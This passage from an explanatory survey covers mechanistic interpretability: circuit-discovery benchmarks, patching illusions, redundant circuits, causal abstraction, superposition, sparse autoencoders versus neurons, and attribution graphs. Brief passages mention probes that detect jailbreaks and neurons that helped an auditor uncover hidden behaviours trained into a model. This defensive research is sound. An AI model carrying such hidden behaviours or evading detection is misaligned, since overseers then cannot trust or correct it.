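$$(z' - z)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial z}.$$

The estimate requires two forward passes for the activations and one backward pass for the gradients. It assumes that $m$ changes linearly between $z$ and $z'$, which is often wrong, so a more accurate version averages the gradient over several points between them (integrated gradients). Other methods learn a mask over the edges by gradient descent, training it to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible.

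The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, compares these methods. Mueller and colleagues define a circuit's faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the logit difference with every component ablated. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means it matches the model. They build circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and measure the average distance of $f$ from 1, so lower scores are better:

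| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | Questions about colours, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

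Exact patching of every edge did not always get the best score. It scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5. It was so slow that the researchers used fewer examples, and testing edges one at a time can miss the effect of removing many together. In a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, the best method ranked a true edge above a false one 81% of the time, so good scores on the other models don't guarantee that a method has found the right edges.

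Later entries have improved on some of these results. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe gains from averaging several methods and from dropping edges whose effect changes sign across examples. Dropping these edges gave a score of 0.01 on IOI in Qwen 2.5, but it did worse than plain attribution patching on the colour questions in Llama 3.1, scoring 0.45 against 0.09. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), RelP, a newer attribution method, scored best on three of five Llama 3.1 tasks and second best on the other two.

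Some methods don't use patching. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen and colleagues traced contributions backwards through a single run of GPT-2 and recovered the main connections of the IOI circuit. The heads that Wang and colleagues had named appeared near the top of the ranking in at least 95% of cases. But components in the first layer also had large contributions on every prompt, including prompts with three unrelated names, so a component can contribute a lot to the output without doing anything specific to the task.

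### One task in several forms and languages

Most circuits are averages over many prompts, which can hide differences between the prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. For every head that attends strongly to a token, the method splits the vectors the head reads into "signals". Each signal is what one earlier component wrote along one direction that the head's QK matrix responds to. The method then finds a small set of signals whose removal would lower the attention weight below a threshold.

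In GPT-2, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. When the correct name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a Name Mover head responds to that mark. When the correct name comes first, the same Name Mover head receives quite different signals. In Pythia 160M, the circuits depended more on the wording of the sentence.

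Franco and colleagues also gave the multilingual model mGPT the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model used many of the same heads in all four languages, but the signals passing between them were often specific to one language. Finding the same heads at work in two languages therefore doesn't establish that the heads are using the same information. Prompts grouped first by sentence structure and then by language, so some signals must be shared. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and distance in the language family tree. This correlation is based on only six language pairs, and Franco and colleagues call it suggestive.

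### When interventions mislead

Wang and colleagues discovered the Backup Name Movers when they ablated all three Name Movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. Testing only the Name Movers could have led someone to conclude that they hardly mattered. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors spare capacity. In a 2023 study, McGrath and colleagues named this kind of compensation the hydra effect.

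Patching can also create an effect that the normal computation doesn't have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed this in 2023 for patches along a single direction. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the name, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. Patching either entry alone doesn't change the output. But patching the direction (1, 1) from the activation (1, 0) into (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), which changes the second entry and therefore the output. A researcher could conclude that the model reads the name from this direction, although it never does so on normal inputs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that good explanations can also count as illusions under the 2023 team's definition, and that the team's examples from real models resulted from how it had trained and evaluated its directions.

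Even without an illusion, a faithfulness score means little unless the ablation is known, because the score depends on what replaces the missing activations. *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. On MIB, attribution patching scored 0.03 for IOI in GPT-2 when the search used activations from corrupted prompts and 0.29 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this difference because MIB also evaluates circuits with corrupted prompts.

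A circuit that passes tests on a sample of prompts may still fail on other prompts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches for circuits using neural network verification, a set of techniques for proving that a property holds for every input in a specified range.

### One behaviour, many circuits

Calling a circuit "the" IOI circuit implies that there is only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. In every case, several circuits reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests for matching the same network.

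Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. They learned a mask that picked out an IOI circuit, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Each produced the right name every time, even with all other edges set to zero. After 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

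They narrowed those 11 down to a circuit with three edges, which was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the scores of names. No edges feed the head's queries or keys, so it must attend equally to every available position. It therefore probably lowers the score of "John" more than that of "Mary" simply because "John" occurs twice. That would solve the task, but in the full model the head attends selectively and lowers the score of the right answer.

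This is a reason to doubt the paper's stronger claim that the alternative circuits are all active mechanisms in normal operation. Choosing a thousand edges by gradient descent is a kind of training, and it may assemble a solution that the full model doesn't use. Accuracy is also a lenient test, because the right name only has to score higher than one other name. When Chen and colleagues used another mask-learning method and required circuits to match the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, any two circuits shared at least 34% of their combined edges, compared with a minimum of 6% when the circuits only had to get the right name.

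Stricter tests leave fewer circuits, but still more than one. ACDC found different circuits when the researchers changed only the arbitrary order in which it visited the heads of each layer. Chen and colleagues still regard each circuit as causally relevant, but as one of many ways the model can carry out the task. One circuit may be enough to explain how a model can produce an answer, but disabling a behaviour requires knowing about the others.

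### Does the network implement a given algorithm?

Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm, which a list of heads and edges doesn't specify. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables that depend on each other, proposes which part of an activation corresponds to each variable, and then makes the same change in the algorithm and the network. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, the algorithm adds 17 and 25 and has a variable for the carry, which is 1. Replacing it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, changes the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32. If the proposed part of the activation represents the carry, patching in its value from a run on 30 + 47 should also change the network's answer to 32. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree.

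Results on MIB varied widely between variables. With a method that learns which directions to swap, the best layer of Llama 3.1 reached 99% for the answer to an easy science question, but 65% for the carry in addition. The lower score probably means that the model either doesn't add quite the way children learn to in school or represents the carry in a form the method couldn't capture.

That second possibility suggests allowing more flexible maps between activations and variables. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the map can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions every network matches every algorithm. An activation usually still identifies the input, so a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm itself and then select an activation that produces the desired output. In one experiment, their maps reached 100%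 interchange intervention accuracy on IOI with a language model that had random weights and couldn't do the task.

One reply is to make the map part of the hypothesis and restrict it in advance. The method that reached 99% can only rotate the activation and swap some of the resulting coordinates, so it can compute little itself. But Sutter and colleagues point out that this restriction comes from the assumption that networks represent variables along straight directions, not from the definition of causal abstraction. That assumption has known exceptions, such as the circle of weekdays. There is also a practical reason to loosen the restriction, since Arad and colleagues report that non-linear maps substantially improved results on this part of MIB. Testing on new inputs helps catch maps that have memorised their answers, and MIB keeps a private set of IOI sentences with unfamiliar names for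 this purpose. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much of the accuracy comes from the map.

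## Are neurons or learned features the right units to study?

Most circuit studies treat an MLP as a single component, although it contains thousands of neurons. Explaining what an MLP does requires breaking it into smaller parts, and researchers disagree about which parts to use. Options include the neurons themselves and features that a second network learns from the model's activations. From about 2023, most of the field worked with learned features because neurons seemed too tangled to study directly. Several results in autumn 2026 reopened the question.

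### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Neurons have one advantage over arbitrary directions in activation space because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which may encourage individual neurons to take on distinct roles during training. The residual stream's entries aren't treated separately in this way, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's output essentially unchanged.

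*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and argued that the connections between them form meaningful algorithms. Some neurons were easy to describe, such as those that detect curves, but one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to seemingly unrelated inputs. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. In one small model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so one can infer little about the input from knowing that the neuron is active.

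In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 and tested how well each description predicted the neuron's activity. According to the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the descriptions accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

A neuron can be polysemantic just because the directions that represent features don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features, and it represents one feature as (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are at right angles, so a researcher can separate the features perfectly by rotating the axes. When there are more features than neurons, no rotation can give every feature its own axis.

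### Superposition

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The simplest case to work out by hand has three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

The activation is the sum of the active features' directions. A later component reads each feature with a dot product and may then replace negative results with zero.

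| Active features | Activation | Readings | After the cut-off at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the cut-off removes all the interference. When two are active, each comes out at half strength, and a later component can't distinguish them from two features that really were half as strong. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the information is lost.

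Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive on most inputs. If each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then exactly one is active on 2.9% of inputs and two or more on only 0.03%. If each is active on half of inputs, two or more are active on 50%.

Elhage and colleagues observed this in small networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all five features were always active, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a value of 1 adds 0.31 to the reading for each of its neighbours, which a cut-off at zero does not remove.

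High-dimensional spaces have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions. Two random unit vectors in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.009 in magnitude. If 50 other features are active at strength 1, their combined interference with a reading of one feature is typically about 0.06. With 5,000 active, it is about 0.64, enough to obscure a feature of strength 0.5.

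Superposition may also explain polysemantic neurons. If the two axes of the plane are neurons, the horizontal neuron takes the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three features, so it responds to all of them. In that case, which features share a neuron depends on what happened to interfere least, and the mixture has no meaning of its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network stores features this way, a researcher might recover them by looking for directions that are rarely active. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that does this. It takes an activation $x$ from the model, computes a strength $f_i$ for each entry in a large dictionary, and rebuilds the activation from the entries' directions $d_i$:

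$$f = \max(0,\; W x + c), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

Gradient descent adjusts $W$, $c$, $b$ and the directions to make the loss $L$ small. The squared distance penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The last term penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Each direction has length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. The loss doesn't measure whether features are meaningful, so researchers look for meaning afterwards by reading the texts on which each feature is most active.

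Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the experiment that made the method popular. In 2023, Anthropic trained a small language model with 512 neurons, then trained autoencoders with dictionaries of about 2,000 to 100,000 features on its activations. A human rater scored how interpretable the neurons and features were on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12.

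Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's main commercial models. The largest dictionary had 34 million features, though about 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When researchers held that feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah wrote that a year earlier superposition would have topped his list of open problems.

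### Objections to learned features, and replies

A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds an activation exactly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a model's activations at one layer are replaced with the autoencoder's version, the model predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a whole circuit requires autoencoders at many layers, which can increase the loss further. Papers often obscured this by reporting the raw increase in loss, but an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes much more training than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because later improvements require far more computing power.

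Leo Gao, who had trained autoencoders on GPT-4 at OpenAI, basically agreed, but proposed judging autoencoders on both reconstruction and how well people can explain their features. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also agreed, though he said the conversion into computing power is hard to do accurately. He guessed that the method could be useful despite these errors.

The penalty on total strength can also distort the features. Suppose the activation for the word "short" is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for words that begin with S and one for this particular word. Using two dictionary entries adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, while a single entry that points along the sum adds only √2 ≈ 1.41. Training therefore favours one entry for "short" that includes the S direction, and the entry for words beginning with S does not activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues found many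 such gaps in 2024 and called the problem feature absorption. A researcher who checks only the texts on which the S entry is active would not notice it.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these features help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. The requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks unlike its training data. No single feature could separate even the training examples well. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training autoencoders on chat data closed about half of that gap.

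The team then made this line of work a lower priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's wider turn from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

Peng, Movva and colleagues replied in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Training a probe requires knowing what to look for, whereas an autoencoder can find a property that nobody thought to label. This is a fair answer to the detection result, but it claims much less for autoencoders than early enthusiasts had hoped, which was that the dictionary would list the model's own concepts.

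Another reply concerns steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at both steering and detecting concepts. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov then showed that researchers had often steered with the wrong features, choosing ones that detect a concept well in the input but have little effect on the output. Choosing features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times better, about as good as methods trained on labelled examples.

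Results from networks that have learned nothing are harder to explain away. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. In many settings, automated tests rated the features of the random networks about as easy to describe as those of the trained ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites this study among others and compares such results to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that appeared to respond to social emotions. The standard analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance.

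Random weights still preserve some of the text's structure, since each token gives a different vector, and an autoencoder can pick out individual tokens from these vectors. Heap and colleagues' experiment shows that a high describability score is not evidence of learned computation. It does not show that all learned features are artefacts, because features from trained models tended to be more abstract. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, such as a random network.

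The features in a dictionary also depend on the random seed, the number that sets the autoencoder's starting weights. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in this seed. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Older autoencoders that used the penalty above were more stable than newer designs. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. Defenders of dictionaries can accept this, since two dictionaries can both be accurate and contain different features. But neurons have the advantage of being the same for everyone who downloads the model.

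### Was superposition the wrong diagnosis?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the AI company Goodfire, rejected much of this history in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition and that most neurons in current models have understandable functions.

The essay returns to InceptionV1, where Cammarata and Olah found a car neuron in 2019 that seemed to pass its information to several unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, with the car stored in a combination of dog neurons for a later layer to extract. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network extracts it, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata also explains the famous cat-and-car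 neuron more simply, as responding to a V shape common to cats and cars.

Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also mostly interpretable. Smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger networks divided between several neurons. Under superposition, a smaller network would be expected to put more unrelated things in each neuron.

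In the essay, Cammarata estimates how many neuron "poles" in language models have one main job. Neurons in current models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, which add opposite vectors to the residual stream, so Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

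Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends what it already detects to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to voyages and steam engines. Whether that is one job or several depends on how weak an activation counts and how broad a topic can be. Cammarata wanted to leave the number out, but early readers felt lost without one. Judging relatedness after the fact is also risky, because people are good at finding links between things. A car and a cat's face share a V shape, but many other objects have that shape too,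 and the neuron might not respond to them. To test such an explanation, a researcher has to use it to predict the neuron's response to new inputs.

Evidence from other vision networks is less favourable to neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Explanations based on the network's principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, were more complete and easier to understand than those based on neurons. Sparse autoencoders have also found curve detectors in InceptionV1's early layers that no single neuron had revealed. Cammarata attributes many of the old problems to old architectures, which could explain the AlexNet result.

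Even if every neuron has a single function, a transformer still has superposition in its residual stream. Neurons far outnumber the stream's dimensions, so if most of them write something distinct, their output vectors must overlap. Cammarata's case for neurons as good units is strongest for the MLP neurons themselves and applies less to the stream that connects them.

### Testing neurons by ablation and prediction

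Before the essay, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* had challenged the standard view by showing that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders. On a subject-verb agreement test, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

Goodfire published its own technical results in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The neurons work slightly differently from those in the original transformer. Each multiplies two readings of the incoming vector $x$:

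$$s = \mathrm{SiLU}(x \cdot g)\,(x \cdot u), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The first factor acts as a gate. When $x \cdot g$ is 5, the gate is about 4.97, and when it is −5, the gate is about −0.03, so the neuron is almost off. When the gate is open, the neuron's activation has the same sign as $x \cdot u$.

The experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in each layer. In all layers at once, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Bushnaq's estimate for sparse autoencoders was for a replacement at a single layer. But Bushnaq's warning about loss still applies, since a small percentage increase can represent a lot of training in a very good model.

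They then traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some really were polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes a related approach to polysemantic neurons in three other open language models. It separates the kinds of text that activate a neuron and describes each kind on its own. These descriptions matched the neurons' activity better than descriptions made in a single pass.

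The most useful part of the Goodfire study tests the descriptions of neurons. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description, which the researchers gave to a separate model. It had to do three things:

- Predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulate the neuron's activation token by token. The researchers removed the neuron and put the simulated values in its place. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
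- Write new text to activate the neuron. This text produced stronger activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The prediction test is fairly easy. If a neuron responds to Colorado, even a search for the word "Colorado" would distinguish most of the passages that activate it from random text. Distinguishing them from similar passages that don't activate the neuron would be a harder test. The simulation is better evidence because inserting a wrong value affects the rest of the computation, but it covers only activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, where Tigges and colleagues argue neurons have most of their effect.

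### What a neuron writes

Researchers usually describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it. In two posts on Anthropic's alignment blog in November 2026, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. Each neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, however varied its inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which translates them into vocabulary tokens.

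In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neuron 2760 in layer 28 is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the token "John" in both cases, though its inputs alone make it look polysemantic. An automated description of those inputs does not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This does not show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could add one concept in one case and an unrelated one in another. Even though its vector is fixed, a neuron can do this if the vector's positive and negative directions mean different things. The lens can also miss anything that does not correspond to a token.

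Shone and Dunlap also addressed two other common objections to studying neurons. The first is that layers represent the same concept differently, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second is that facts are spread over too many neurons to follow. Making the model get a fact wrong did usually require changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

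In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then used neurons for practical tasks, choosing them by what activates them and what they write. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had similarly found that a good probe is hard to beat with sparse autoencoders when labels are available. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, without any further training. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that additional training had given a model.

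### Larger models use more neurons per token

The Goodfire ablation covered one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated it on 23 open models with up to 35 billion weights. For each model, they measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The table shows the ordinary models, which have no experts:

| Family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
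|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the total number of neurons in Gemma 3 grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose. The largest Gemma 3 model, which has 62 layers, needs an average of about 4,600 neurons per layer for each token. Researchers typically set sparse autoencoders to use tens or a few hundred features per layer, though with greater reconstruction error.

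The follow-up doesn't refute Cammarata's estimate, because a model can use many neurons that each have a clear function. But clean neurons are less reassuring when there are this many, since nobody can follow 286,000 contributions to one token, however well labelled they are. Part of the increase may come from how it is measured. Larger models have lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms and requires keeping more of the model intact.

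The choice of a mixture-of-experts model also makes the original result look better. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one "shared" expert that processes every token. If its neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same limit. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. They had not yet checked whether this happens in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

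### How much would labelled neurons explain?

The sharpest criticism of the October essay was that it claimed too much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), another summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, describes the views of three critics. Chris Potts of Stanford, who co-wrote *AxBench*, considered the essay little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression.

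The charge that the essay was a hunch has weakened since the November papers, which quantified several of its claims. There is no agreed way to measure what share of a model people understand, so Hilton's figure is best read as a judgment of how much remains to be understood. It is also compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a list of what each neuron responds to would not explain how the neurons work together. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, and that some readers took the essay's claims too far.

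Another objection is that the results may depend on the texts used to get them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected, so researchers should test descriptions of neurons on unusual inputs, such as jailbreaks, random words, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. At a minimum, an explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. The label "Colorado" for a neuron might pass a test on ordinary web text, where it adds little to what the passage already says, but not help anyone predict how the model will respond to a jailbreak.

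## Can the computation behind one answer be traced?

Knowing what each neuron responds to does not show which ones produced a particular answer, or by what steps. To investigate this, Anthropic's researchers drew attribution graphs of the influence between features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku and also reports features shared between languages.

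### Replacing the MLPs

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the model, but not the step that produced it. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a few features from a large dictionary, so it can stand in for the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature strengths $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

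$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\right), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k\to\ell}\, a^k .$$

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training minimises the squared distance between the predicted and true MLP outputs, plus a penalty on active features. The penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

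The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token. The researchers also trained one with 10 million features on a small 18-layer model. When the transcoder replaced all of the small model's MLPs, the model's top prediction matched the original's in 50% of tests. The tests excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

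Letting features write to several layers simplifies the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer. But if the original model strengthens its representation of Copenhagen in stages, the simpler graph doesn't show those stages.

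### Building the graph and testing it

A replacement that matches the original only half the time can't be used to explain the original's answers, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record its activations, and add an error term at every layer and position equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's output. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because of the error terms.

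With these parts frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between them, through the residual stream and through what attention heads copy. For example, if a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2. If everything else contributes 1, the total is 3. These contributions are the edges of the graph.

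Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign, and rescale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is now the table of these shares, the influence of every node on every other through paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I .$$

Suppose the "Texas" node supplies 50% of the input to the "say Austin" node, which supplies 40% of the output's input. If "Texas" also supplies 10% of the output's input directly, its total influence on the output is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the share of behaviour it explains by 20%.

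Hundreds of nodes can remain, and people have to label them. They read texts on which a feature is active, check which output tokens it promotes, and group features that play the same role on the prompt being studied. Three features for different uses of the word "digital" became one group in a graph about an acronym, because only the initial D mattered there. This takes judgement. In a graph about Michael Jordan, for example, one group included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

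The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Some of the changes in other features follow automatically from how the researchers intervene, so Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the output.

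### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could identify the state and then recall its capital. The graph contained the two-step route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "say a capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct positive connection from Dallas to Austin.

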